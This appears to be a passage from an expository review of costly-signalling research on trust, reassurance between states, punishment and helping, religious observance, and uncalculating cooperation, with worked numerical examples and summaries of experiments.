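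The four rows are hard to compare with one another. At a cost of 0, X pays nothing in any version, so the four threats are effectively the same. Yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. The wording of the versions probably explains much of this gap. Threats with reducible costs had the lowest score at a cost of 0, and at a cost of 2 they still scored below a tied-hands threat with a cost of 0. The experiments are therefore good evidence that adding a reducible cost makes a threat more believable, but poor evidence that a small reducible cost is more convincing than a small cost of another kind.

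A survey about imaginary countries can show how people interpret a cost. Quek assigned the versions at random, and respondents had no history or loyalties to influence their answers. But Country X has no real intentions, so the survey can't show whether they are right. It also can't show whether determined governments are more likely than bluffers to pay such costs, which an observer needs to know to estimate the likelihood ratio.

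Respondents lost nothing by misjudging X. In an earlier study, Quek had people play a similar game for money, and receivers were as likely to give way without a costly signal as with one. National leaders might also react differently from the public, although he cites a study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals in much the same way.

### Resolve and reassurance

Country X wanted others to believe that it would fight. In *reassurance*, a state wants others to believe that it will not attack or exploit them, as the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the United States to believe in the 1980s. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the temptations to lie are opposite. A state making threats may pretend to want more than it does, while an aggressor offering reassurance pretends to want less. Someone who asks to be trusted with money is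 offering reassurance, so a signal that makes threats believable may not help him.

Reassurance matters most in a *security dilemma*, where two peaceful states arm against each other because neither can be sure the other is peaceful. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that costly signals can resolve the dilemma if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model with simple payoffs.

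Two states meet twice. At each meeting, both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate, for example by withdrawing troops from a border, or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other holds back gets −1. These payoffs are the same for both types, but the others differ:

- A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation.
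- An aggressor gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it takes advantage.

The first meeting may concern a smaller or larger matter than the second, so its payoffs are multiplied by a number, s.

Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, and the two meetings matter equally (s = 1). Suppose also that peaceful states cooperate at the first meeting, and at the second only with a partner that cooperated at the first. A peaceful state that follows this plan has a one-in-three chance of getting 2 twice and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, for an average of 2/3. If it held back at the first meeting, it would average only 1/3.

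The figures are reversed for an aggressor, which averages 2/3 by holding back and would average 1/3 by cooperating at first in order to take advantage later. Since each type does better by acting on its true motives, a state that cooperates at the first meeting must be peaceful. Both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but cooperation is informative because an aggressor that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit a peaceful partner.

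The size of the first concession is crucial. If the first meeting matters half as much as the second, an aggressor averages 1/2 by cooperating and 1/3 by holding back, so it makes the small concession to get at the larger prize. If the first meeting matters three times as much, a peaceful state averages 2/3 by cooperating and 1 by holding back, so it does not take the risk. Let t be the probability that the other state is peaceful, and suppose that t is below 1/2. The same comparisons then show that the first concession separates the types when:

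2t < s < 2t / (1 − 2t)

Below this range an aggressor would make the concession too, and above it the concession would be too risky for a peaceful state that might be wrong about its partner. When t is 1/3, s can be anywhere between 2/3 and 2. The range exists however low t is, and Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other. This contradicts *offensive realists*, who hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. When t is 1/10, s must be between 0.2 and 0.25, so a state that misjudges the stakes even slightly will miss the range.

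Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, most of them students, play this game for money. They varied the chance that a partner was peaceful from 1/3 to 2/3, and the first-round stakes from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. Peaceful players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts.

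These pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts, however. Even at the best level of stakes, only a little over 40% of them cooperated in the second round. The figure rose to 54% when players had a two-thirds chance of meeting a peaceful partner, a condition in which the model predicts 100%. A well-chosen concession is evidence of good intent, but a peaceful sender can't count on it to secure cooperation.

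### Why reassurance costs honest senders more

In Kydd's model, a peaceful state has to take a risk to show that it is peaceful. Yoder argues that this is typical of reassurance, whereas a determined state can often show its resolve without losing anything, and may even gain by it. It can make a public threat that it means to carry out, or buy weapons that it means to use. A peaceful state that cuts its army becomes less able to attack the country it wants to reassure, but also less able to defend itself against everyone else. It could sign an arms treaty instead, but an aggressor would also sign any treaty that did not put it at a disadvantage, and a treaty that did would leave a peaceful state exposed too.

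Public promises are also less useful for reassurance. Voters who would punish a leader for abandoning a threat may not mind if he abandons a concession to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not appear.

Since peaceful states have these reasons not to disarm, an observer learns little from seeing a state keep its weapons.

Reassurance is even harder for a state that is growing stronger, because an aggressor has good reason to behave well until others can no longer stop it. In Kydd's model, only the relative stakes of the two meetings matter, so doubling the value of the second has the same effect as halving the value of the first. If the chance of a peaceful partner is one in three, either change makes an aggressor glad to make a concession it would otherwise have refused.

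Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when it was cooperating with American-led institutions. American observers could not tell whether China shared their aims or was avoiding opposition while its economy grew. Threats from a rising state do not create this uncertainty, because a state willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger.

An aggressor can also blame its hostile acts on an issue the observer cares little about. Nazi Germany, for example, presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A state bargaining over a known dispute has more reason to be candid about its priorities, because it wants concessions on whatever it values most.

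Yoder bases his comparison on signals other scholars have described, not on a count of how often governments use them. He does not claim that reassurance is impossible. He also treats tying hands as costless for a sincere sender, which is true only if the sender is sure he will still want to keep his promise when the time comes.

### Promises the sender can cancel

Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about tied hands, argues that states avoid binding themselves to go to war because fighting the wrong war could be disastrous. Every alliance treaty since 1945, he says, contains wording that leaves members some freedom to stay out of a war. Allowing for that wording, he finds no clear violations of these treaties. But this record is weak evidence of reliability, because the wording makes it easy to stay out of a war without breaking the treaty.

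Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models promises whose penalties are too weak to stop everyone from breaking them. A state decides whether to join an institution that will penalise it for breaking the rules, and a second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first. Suppose keeping the rules is worth 12 to a reliable state and 6 to an unreliable one, and breaking them is worth 15 to either before any penalty. Without a penalty, both would break the rules. A penalty of 10 would make both keep them, because breaking them would then be worth only 5.

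With a penalty of 5, a state that breaks the rules is left with 10. The reliable state keeps the rules and the unreliable state breaks them, but both gain by joining, so both join. The second state therefore learns nothing from the decision to join, and should cooperate only if its starting estimate is above the trust threshold.

An entry cost between 10 and 12 solves the problem because only reliable states would join. At a cost of 11, for example, a reliable state still gains 1, while an unreliable state would lose 1. The same cost for every state works here, unlike in the one-round trust example, because the penalty of 5 makes betrayal worth less to an unreliable state than cooperation is worth to a reliable one. So a penalty too weak to prevent betrayal can still allow an upfront cost to separate reliable states from unreliable ones.

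The penalty is much less useful if the sender controls it, as a company does when it writes its own rules of conduct. Suppose the sender announces a fine of 10 for breaking his promise but can cancel the fine at any time, losing only 2 through embarrassment. If he wants to break the promise, he cancels the fine first and keeps 13. In the numerical example, even the reliable state would do this, since keeping the promise is worth only 12. Both types would make this promise, so it is no better as evidence than cheap talk. A penalty can deter a sender by no more than he would lose by escaping it, so an observer should judge the penalty by that loss rather than by how severe it sounds.

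Instalment costs have the same weakness. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender can't avoid, perhaps because dismantling a base would cost more than keeping it, from those the sender could stop paying. An observer can count what the sender has already paid, but should count future payments only to the extent that stopping them would be expensive. A deposit is safer if someone other than the sender holds it.

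Some promises are informative even though they hardly bind anyone. Martin describes Jana von Stein's 2005 study of an article in the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states agree not to restrict certain currency payments. Von Stein found that signing had little effect on what states did afterwards but distinguished states that could comply easily from those that could not. Foreign investors seem to have been harder to convince in another case Martin cites. Yoram Haftel found that investment responded to treaties protecting foreign investors only if both countries had ratified them, not if they had merely signed.

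If the sender can cancel his promise, the observer may also get a warning, provided that cancelling takes time and she can see him do it. Suppose she could gain 10 or lose 10 by trusting him, which puts the trust threshold at 1/2. If the warning would let her avoid half of the loss, the threshold falls to 1/3. She knows no more about his motives than before, but she would lose less if she were wrong about them.

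## Punishing, helping and religious observance as signs of trustworthiness

Most people ask for trust without making a formal commitment of the kind governments make in treaties or car dealers make in guarantees, so neighbours and colleagues have to judge them by their everyday conduct, such as what they do when someone cheats a third person, or whether they keep the rules of their religion. Such conduct is often costly, and researchers can test whether people who bear the cost receive more trust and whether they deserve that trust.

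### Why punishing can cost the trustworthy less

An employee may report a colleague for overcharging a customer, even though the colleague has not harmed the employee. This is *third-party punishment*. It takes effort and may provoke revenge, and most of the benefit goes to other people. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue that punishers can make up for this because others trust them more afterwards.

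In their model, a trustworthy sender is one who earns more by honouring trust than by betraying it, which is close to Hardin's sense of the word. A sender sometimes loses less by punishing than he gains by being trusted, and sometimes loses more. Trustworthy senders and opportunists alike punish only in the first case, so the signal works if that case arises more often for trustworthy senders.

Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, punishing a cheat discourages further cheating, and the victim may return the favour or an employer may reward it. People with lasting relationships, or with a boss who rewards cooperation, gain more from punishing and also have more reason to be trustworthy. Second, trustworthy people tend to attract more partners, who can protect them from revenge or join in the punishment.

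Suppose that 40% of trustworthy senders and 10% of opportunists lose little by punishing, proportions that fit one of the paper's simulations. Suppose also that there are two opportunists for every trustworthy sender, and that the observer could lose as much as she could gain. Of 300 senders, 40 trustworthy ones and 20 opportunists will punish. A punisher therefore has a 2/3 chance of being trustworthy, so the observer should trust him. Only 60 of the 240 senders who don't punish are trustworthy, so she shouldn't trust them.

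It makes sense for her to demand punishment if trusting a punisher pays on average and trusting a non-punisher loses on average. Let b = pG be the expected gain from trusting an unknown sender, and c = (1 − p)L the expected loss. The two conditions are then:

- P(cheap if trustworthy) / P(cheap if opportunist) > c / b
- P(costly if opportunist) / P(costly if trustworthy) > b / c

In the example, the ratios on the left are 4 and 1.5, while c/b is 2 and b/c is 1/2, so both conditions hold. If there were instead two trustworthy senders for every opportunist, b/c would be 2 and the observer would gain by trusting non-punishers too, since 120 of the 210 would be trustworthy. Nobody would then need to punish to win her trust.

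When c is greater than b, she would refuse a sender she knew nothing about, and if both conditions hold, punishing as a signal is the only equilibrium. When b is greater than c, there is another equilibrium in which nobody punishes and she trusts everyone.

### When the sender could also have helped

The employee who reported his colleague could perhaps have refunded the customer. Helping a victim should be better evidence of trustworthiness than punishing a cheat, because helping and honouring trust both mean giving something up for someone else's benefit.

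Suppose helping takes little sacrifice for 80% of trustworthy senders but only 10% of opportunists, and that within each type the sacrifice needed to help is unrelated to the sacrifice needed to punish. In the original population of 300, punishing but not helping would take little sacrifice for 8 trustworthy senders and 18 opportunists. A sender who punished without helping would therefore have a 31% chance of being trustworthy, slightly below the starting estimate of 33%, while one who helped without punishing would have a 73% chance. The observer should judge senders by helping alone, and senders then have no reason to punish for the sake of their reputation.

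Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions with about 1,200 pairs of participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In the first stage, one person decided whether to share money with another, and an uninvolved third person decided whether to pay to punish the first for not sharing. The sender of the signal played the person who could share, the person who could punish, or both in turn with different partners. He knew that an observer would then play a trust game with him and could base her decision on what he had done. The differences below are in percentage points of the money that a player could send or return.

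| | Only punishing possible | Both possible | Only helping possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra money sent to punishers | 16 | 4 | – |
| Extra money punishers returned | 8 | −0.3 | – |
| Senders who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra money sent to helpers | – | 37 | 39 |
| Extra money helpers returned | – | 22 | 25 |

When punishing was the only signal, observers trusted punishers more, and punishers were more trustworthy. When senders could also help, fewer of them punished, and punishers returned no more than non-punishers after controlling for helping. Observers still sent punishers 4 points more, so they slightly overvalued punishment as a signal. Helping was strong evidence of trustworthiness whether or not senders could also punish.

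An observer therefore has to consider what else the sender could have done. A manager who sacks an employee for cheating customers gives those customers some reason to trust him if that was all he could do, but less if he could also have repaid them and chose not to. Jordan and colleagues think this explains why earlier experiments disagreed. Punishers gained a lot of trust in an experiment where observers had no information about helping, but little in another where observers had that information.

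Fear of revenge seems unlikely to explain why observers treated punishers well, because a sender in the trust game cannot retaliate. In a further experiment, some observers instead played an ultimatum game, in which the observer offers the sender a share of some money and the sender can reject the offer at a cost to both. Observers have reason to offer more to someone who is likely to retaliate, but they offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers. In the trust game, the difference was again 16 points.

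The experiments support the model's predictions better than its explanation of them. Jordan and colleagues relied on habits that participants brought from daily life and did not vary the cost of punishing or the rewards of being trustworthy, so the results don't show that punishers returned more because punishing was less costly for them. The theory also doesn't require punishers to think about their reputation, since moral outrage may lead people to punish even when nobody is watching.

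### Why punishment is more ambiguous

People can punish out of spite or rivalry as well as fairness, so punishing might be weaker evidence of trustworthiness than helping, even when the sender can't do both. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, tested this by giving each participant only one of the two options. Some could pay to fine a person who had kept 45 of 50 cents and given 5 to someone else, and others could pay to compensate the recipient. Each cent spent on a fine cost the person fined one cent, so punishing couldn't raise a participant's earnings relative to his.

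Of those who could punish, 58% spent nothing, compared with 29% of those who could help. In one version of the experiment, an observer then chose one of two of these people as her partner in a trust game. When the two had spent different amounts, she chose the bigger spender in 36 of 56 cases (64%) for punishing and 63 of 65 cases (97%) for helping.

People who had spent more on punishing or helping returned more in the trust game, so both acts were evidence of trustworthiness. The main difference was that people who had spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy than people who had spent nothing on punishing, so observers could learn more from a failure to help. Failing to act is stronger evidence of untrustworthiness when most honest people act, and more people helped than punished.

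Observers preferred to choose helpers, but they entrusted about as much money to punishers as to helpers. Participants spent more on punishing and helping when they knew an observer would see, but competing to be chosen had no clear further effect. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that being chosen may have been too uncertain a reward, since the chosen partner might receive nothing.

Only about half of the participants in these roles answered every comprehension question correctly, but excluding those who had misunderstood the incentives did not change the results on spending or trustworthiness. Batistoni and colleagues did not preregister their predictions. They also warn that the preference for helpers may not hold everywhere, because people choosing a leader sometimes prefer someone who punishes.

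### Observance and trust across religions

A religious fast may affect whom people trust, even though it neither punishes a wrongdoer nor helps a victim. *Why aren't we all hutterites?* discusses the anthropologist William Irons's theory that religious behaviour is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment to a group. Such signs might help members recognise partners who will cooperate.

But an unbeliever can fast or give money to a church as easily as a believer can. *Religious signaling and prosociality* (Northover, Quillien and colleagues, 2024) reviews several explanations of why unbelievers might not. One is that believers expect more in return, such as a reward in the afterlife. The review mentions a Catholic priest who had lost his faith and called going to Mass "just a waste of time". He expected to gain less from the same hour in church than a believer would.

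Religious observance, such as fasting, can separate believers from unbelievers. It separates honest people from opportunists only if believers are also more likely to honour trust, perhaps because they expect God to punish cheating. An observer who trusts someone for fasting assumes both that the fast shows belief and that belief makes people honest.

Many observers seem to make this assumption, even about people of another faith. *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations* reports four experiments from 2015 in which Christian participants judged imaginary Christians and Muslims. In two of them, participants rated people who gave 10% of their income to a religious charity as more trustworthy. The effect was the same whether a Christian gave to a Christian charity or a Muslim gave to a Muslim one.

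In the third experiment, a Catholic or Muslim attended a business dinner at a restaurant that served nothing his religion allowed. Participants trusted him more if he went without food than if he ate. They also trusted a man who went without food more than one whose choice they didn't know, so the effect was not only a penalty for hypocrisy. But the effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

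The fourth experiment reversed the question. Participants read about a man who had either returned a lost wallet or kept the money, and judged whether he was more likely to be religious and keep his religion's rules, or religious and ignore them. They tended to associate honesty with keeping the rules and dishonesty with ignoring them, and the second association was stronger for both Catholics and Muslims. Breaking religious rules therefore seems to harm a reputation more than keeping them improves it. The partner-choice experiment showed a similar asymmetry between refusing to help and helping.

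Northover and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans rated a Hindu vegetarian as more trustworthy when he refused meat than when he ate it, whether his reasons were religious or secular. Observers may be responding to his willingness to make sacrifices for his principles rather than specifically to his religion.

Trust across religious lines is less certain outside such imaginary cases. In one study in the review, Christians and Hindus in Mauritius rated photographs of men, some of whom wore a Christian or Hindu symbol. Participants gave lower ratings to men of their own ancestry who wore the other religion's symbol, but didn't send them less money in a trust game.

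Chvaja, Spake and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal religiosity and social support to mothers*, asked mothers in the Pittsburgh area who had helped them over the past year. Mothers who were more religious received more frequent help with housework from Christians, but not from people without a religion. The researchers found no link between religiosity and emotional support from either group. They conclude that religious cooperation depends on a shared religion. But help with housework is an indirect measure of trust, especially since most of these helpers were husbands or close relatives, who would know a mother's character without needing a signal.

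### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Northover and colleagues find the strongest support for the claim that members of a religion see their observant fellow members as trustworthy. They consider the evidence inconclusive on whether observant people are more trustworthy.

In a game on Israeli kibbutzim, or collective communities, two members each claimed part of a pool of 100 shekels. If their claims totaled more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise, the unclaimed money grew by half and they shared it. Religious men who went to synagogue daily claimed less than other participants, but synagogue attendance made no difference among women. In a trust game at a German university, people who took part in more religious rituals returned more money, but the study had only 48 participants.

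Two other studies used a dice game that let people cheat a distant member of their own religion without being caught. Hindus in Mauritius cheated less if they took part more often in a painful ritual involving needles and hooks, but personal prayer and pilgrimage made no difference. On the island of Tanna, in Vanuatu, people who prayed more often cheated less, but churchgoing was unrelated to cheating. The researchers found a link for only two of the five practices they measured.

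Observance can also attract people who need help. Northover and colleagues describe a study of Indonesian households during the financial crisis of the late 1990s. Those that suffered most were the most likely to increase their attendance at communal Qur'an study. Among those that did, the likelihood of being unable to afford necessities fell by 49% over the next four months, compared with 6% among households that did not attend. Economic distress did not increase attendance where banks or microfinance institutions offered credit. The newcomers may have been sincere, but a neighbour who saw a family start attending would have learned at least as much about its finances as about its character.

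### How long communes lasted

Researchers study communes to look for the effects of observance on whole groups. A commune depends on its members' shared work, so one full of opportunists should collapse sooner. In data on 200 American communes from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that religious communes lasted 25.3 years on average and secular ones 6.4 years.

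Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined the rules of 83 nineteenth-century communes. They counted costly requirements such as celibacy, giving up possessions, accepting public criticism from other members, and going without meat, alcohol or jewellery. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no difference.

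If costs alone kept opportunists out, they should have worked in secular communes too. Shaver, DiVietro and Lang (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups*. The difference may be because members of religious groups expect a return on their sacrifices that members of secular groups do not.

But longevity is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because communes also collapsed after persecution or natural disasters. Sosis and Bressler considered economic trouble and internal disputes the best signs that cooperation had failed, yet the number of requirements did not predict whether a commune collapsed for either reason. This weakens the case that the requirements worked by making members cooperate.

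Religion may also matter less than a simple comparison of lifespans suggests. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after allowing for other differences. Survival depended on how many members a commune had, how old it was and whether it owned its land. The data cover only five years and come from a voluntary directory. Allowing for age and size could hide part of religion's effect if religion had helped some communes to grow large and old.

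### Selection and commitment

If demanding rules do help communes last, they could work through *selection* or *commitment*. Selection means the rules keep out people who were never going to cooperate. Commitment means the rules change the people who join, for example by strengthening their loyalty. Rules against owning property or contacting outsiders may also make it harder to leave, so members could stay because they have nowhere else to go. The commune records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

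Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, studied selection without religion. They first used a game to measure how willing 372 Czech students were to cooperate. The students then chose between two groups for five rounds of another game. In each round, every player received 40 crowns and secretly decided how much to pay into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group's four members. One group required its members to show that they intended to contribute by giving up part of their money before each round, with no one receiving it. This cost was 15% of the 40 crowns for some students and 2.5% for others.

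According to Northover and colleagues' summary, 57% of cooperative students and 32% of free-riders joined the costly group when the cost was 15%. Cooperative students were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to join. If half of all students were cooperative, a student who joined would have a 64% chance of being cooperative. The lower cost separated the two types less well.

But the students in the group that gave up 2.5% did best. If everyone contributed all they had left, each player would earn 78 crowns a round in that group and 68 in the group that gave up 15%. The higher cost improved the selection of partners but used up much of what players could gain by cooperating.

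Lang and colleagues discuss two reasons why free-riders might decline to send a costly signal. A free-rider may expect cooperation to collapse before he can recover the cost, as in the earlier example where an observer dropped a thief after one round. Or people who are committed to a group may see the cost as smaller than free-riders do. In the second case, a signal could work even between people who meet only once.

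A lottery provides some evidence that costly practices also change people. Pakistan's government drew lots for visas for the 2006 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, because too many people applied. In a 2009 study described by Northover and colleagues, Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer surveyed 1,605 applicants five to eight months after the pilgrimage. Winners fasted and performed ritual prayers more than losers did, and were more likely to say that non-Muslims were equal to Muslims. Since everyone surveyed had wanted to go, differences in who chooses to make the pilgrimage can't easily explain these results. But the survey measured beliefs and religious habits, so it doesn't show that pilgrims became more trustworthy.

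The distinction matters to a group deciding whether to make a costly practice compulsory. A practice that works only by selection depends on opportunists being free to stay away, so if everyone has to take part and nobody can leave, taking part is no longer evidence of trustworthiness. A practice that changes people could still be useful if it were compulsory.

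## When the wish to be seen weakens the signal

Rewards and audiences weaken a signal as compulsion does, but less completely. They give people who care little about others a reason to do good deeds, so an observer can conclude less from each deed.

### Three motives for one good deed

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) model a person who might do a good deed, such as giving blood, because he cares about the good it does, wants a reward, or wants to be thought well of (the *image motive*). The strength of each motive varies from person to person, and the observer sees only the deed.

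Suppose giving blood costs 10 in time and discomfort. Of 200 people, 100 care about patients, which makes giving worth 12 to them, and the other 100 do not care at all. If the blood bank pays nothing and nobody is watching, only those who care will give. An observer who later learns of a donation can be sure the donor cares.

Suppose that giving blood still costs every donor 10, but the blood bank starts offering a payment that is worth 12 to half of each group and nothing to the rest. The 100 who care still give, but so do 50 who only want the money, and the chance that a donor cares falls to 67%. An audience without payment has the same effect if its praise is worth 12 to half of each group. With both payment and praise, 175 people give if wanting money is unrelated to wanting praise, and the chance that a donor cares is 57%.

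In the full model, people choose how much to contribute. The observer has to decide how much of an unusually large contribution to put down to concern for others. If the motives are unrelated and follow normal distributions, the right share is:

ρ = variance in concern / (variance in concern + y² × variance in love of money + variance due to image)

Here y is the reward for each unit contributed. Suppose people differ as much in their love of money as in their concern for others, and all have the same image motive, so the last term is zero. Then ρ is 1 without a reward, 1/2 with a reward of 1 and 1/5 with a reward of 2. If a person's motives add up to 10 units more than average, the observer should estimate that his concern for others is 10, 5 or 2 units above average, respectively. Differences in *gaming ability*, meaning how easily people can produce the behaviour that observers reward,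 would add another term to the denominator.

The image term is more complicated, because praise is worth seeking only if observers take the deed as evidence. As they learn to discount it, the deed brings less esteem and attracts fewer people who want esteem. Suppose there is no reward and people differ as much in image motives as in concern for others. Then ρ is 1/2 at a visibility of 2, in the model's units, and 1/5 at a visibility of 10. Five times the publicity therefore only doubles the esteem that a contribution brings, from 2 × 1/2 to 10 × 1/5. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that praise and shame work up to a point but are eventually self-limiting.

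An audience can also make a deed universal, and then it reveals nothing. In one of their cases, concern for others ranges from 0 to 1, most people are near the top, and the average is 2/3. Suppose a deed costs 5 and each unit of reputation is worth 9. If everyone does the deed, observers will assume that anyone who stops has no concern for others. A person who stopped would lose 9 × 2/3 = 6 in reputation and save only 5, so even someone with no concern carries on. If nobody does the deed, observers will assume that anyone who starts has the greatest possible concern. That person would gain only 9 × 1/3 = 3 in reputation. Their own concern adds at most 1, and the total of 4 is still less than the cost of 5. Either custom can last, and under both an observer learns nothing about individuals.

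Valid excuses weaken this pressure. If illness sometimes keeps people away and observers can't check who was ill, the people who care least can stay away without being exposed. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, observers who are unsure of people's loyalty may respond by demanding costly displays even from those who claim a legitimate excuse.

When Switzerland introduced postal voting, it made voting easier but also made it harder for neighbours to see who had voted. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Patricia Funk, which found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communities. Voters may have reacted to the loss of visibility.

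### When a reward backfires

A reward can also reduce the number of good deeds. Suppose that each unit of reward adds 1 to the average contribution and that the wish to look generous adds 10 × ρ, with ρ as in the example of the love of money. Without a reward, the wish to look generous adds 10. A reward of 1 adds 1 directly but cuts that 10 to 5, so the average contribution falls by 4. With a reward of 2, the average is 6 lower than with no reward. The reward has to be almost 10 before people contribute as much as they did without one.

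Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. With an offer of about $7, the share of women fell to 30%. The share of men rose to 37%, but that change wasn't statistically significant. When donors could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% of women and 33% of men agreed. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that it matters more to women than to men to be seen, and to see themselves, as caring. The results fit that explanation but don't establish that women and men differ in this way.

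The option of giving the money away seems to have restored the meaning of the donation. But refusing a reward can arouse suspicion too. Imagine that some people don't care what others think of them, while others care about that above all else. Those in the first group who give blood take the money, because they gain nothing by refusing it. A donor who refuses it therefore reveals only that he wants esteem, so an observer assumes that his concern for others is average. He would make a better impression by taking the money, as donors in the first group do, so nobody refuses it. Few people are this extreme, but Bénabou and Tirole show that refusals can also be absent or limited when image motives are weaker.

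### Generosity that might pay

The participants in Gambetta and Székely's experiment did not know that their generosity would matter later. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Diego Gambetta and Wojtek Przepiorka (2014) compared people who did not know this with people who did. Participants chose between a generous and a mean way of splitting money with someone else. Some knew from the start that a trust game would follow and that their choice might affect it, while the others found out afterwards. Before the trust game, some senders could reveal or conceal their true choice, and others could claim whatever they liked about it.

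Observers discounted generosity that might have been strategic. A generous choice persuaded them more if the sender had made it without knowing about the trust game and could not be lying about it. They had good reason to doubt unverified claims of generosity, because ungenerous senders lied when they could and then betrayed trust.

How far an observer should discount a real gift made with an eye to the future depends on how many opportunists the prospect of being trusted attracts. Suppose that 60% of honest senders and 10% of opportunists are generous when they expect nothing in return, and that these figures rise to 75% and 25% when they know a trust game will follow. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3. If the observer starts from even odds, the chance that a generous sender is honest falls from 86% to 75%. That is still far above one half, so she would be wrong to dismiss his gift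 as mere strategy. A mean choice becomes stronger evidence against honesty, because the sender was mean even though generosity might have benefited him. The chance that he is honest falls from 31% to 25%.

### Acting without counting the cost

A friend who agrees to a favour before asking what it involves may seem more dependable than one who asks first, even if both end up doing it. The reason, according to lecture slides by Rand (2016), is that a person who cooperates without calculating is not responding to the details of the situation, so he is likely to cooperate in other situations too.

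Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak turned a related idea into a game in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In each round, the temptation to betray the observer may be small or large. The sender can look at its size before he decides what to do, and the observer sees whether he looked. She then decides whether to continue the relationship. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the condition under which he cooperates without looking and she stays with him only as long as he does so:

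a / (1 − w) > p × small temptation + (1 − p) × large temptation

Here a is what the sender earns from each round of cooperation, w is the probability of another round, and p is the probability that the temptation is small.

Suppose cooperation earns him 10 a round and the relationship lasts three rounds on average, so it is worth 30. Betrayal would bring him 15 in four rounds out of five and 80 in the fifth, an average of 28. He does better by cooperating without looking. But if he looked and saw 80, he would take it.

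The observer gains 10 when her partner cooperates and loses 50 when he betrays her. If he looked at the temptation every time, he would cooperate in four rounds out of five, and she would lose an average of 2 a round. It therefore makes sense for her to leave a partner who looks, even if he then cooperates. A partner who valued the relationship at only 20 would rather take the average temptation of 28, so cooperating without looking is evidence that he values the relationship more than that.

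This works only if the observer can tell whether he looked. If he could look in secret, he would cooperate when the temptation was small and defect when it was 80. A friend who worked out last week how much trouble a favour would be can still say yes without hesitation today.

What the sender chooses not to know also matters. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Jason Dana, Jason Kuang and Roberto Weber in which people could avoid learning how their choices affected others. Many apparent altruists preferred not to know and then chose selfishly. Refusing to weigh one's own losses may be a sign of commitment, but people can also avoid guilt by refusing to consider how their choices harm others.

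Jillian Jordan, who led the study of third-party punishment, tested uncalculating cooperation with Hoffman, Nowak and Rand in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In the first of two experiments, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Both experiments produced the same three results:

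- People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they had reached their decision.
- Observers thought that uncalculating cooperators were more trustworthy than people who cooperated after calculating.
- Uncalculating cooperators really were more trustworthy.

The first result suggests that people use uncalculating cooperation as a signal, rather than only to save themselves the effort of thinking.

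### What the replication tested

A later attempt to replicate part of this work failed. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) considered 41 online experiments published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. Researchers bet on which results would replicate, and the team then repeated the 12 experiments the bets rated most likely to replicate, the 12 rated least likely, and two picked at random, one of which was Jordan's. The replication had 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original, but found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed.

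The new test had a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original, so its failure is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one first reported, but weaker evidence against a small one. Other studies also failed to replicate, as Jordan's did. Only 14 of the 26 repeated experiments succeeded, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size.

Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from each paper. When a paper had several suitable experiments, as this one did, they picked one at random and then looked for its central result. They warn that the outcome may not apply to a paper's other findings. So the failure concerns one result from one of Jordan's two experiments.

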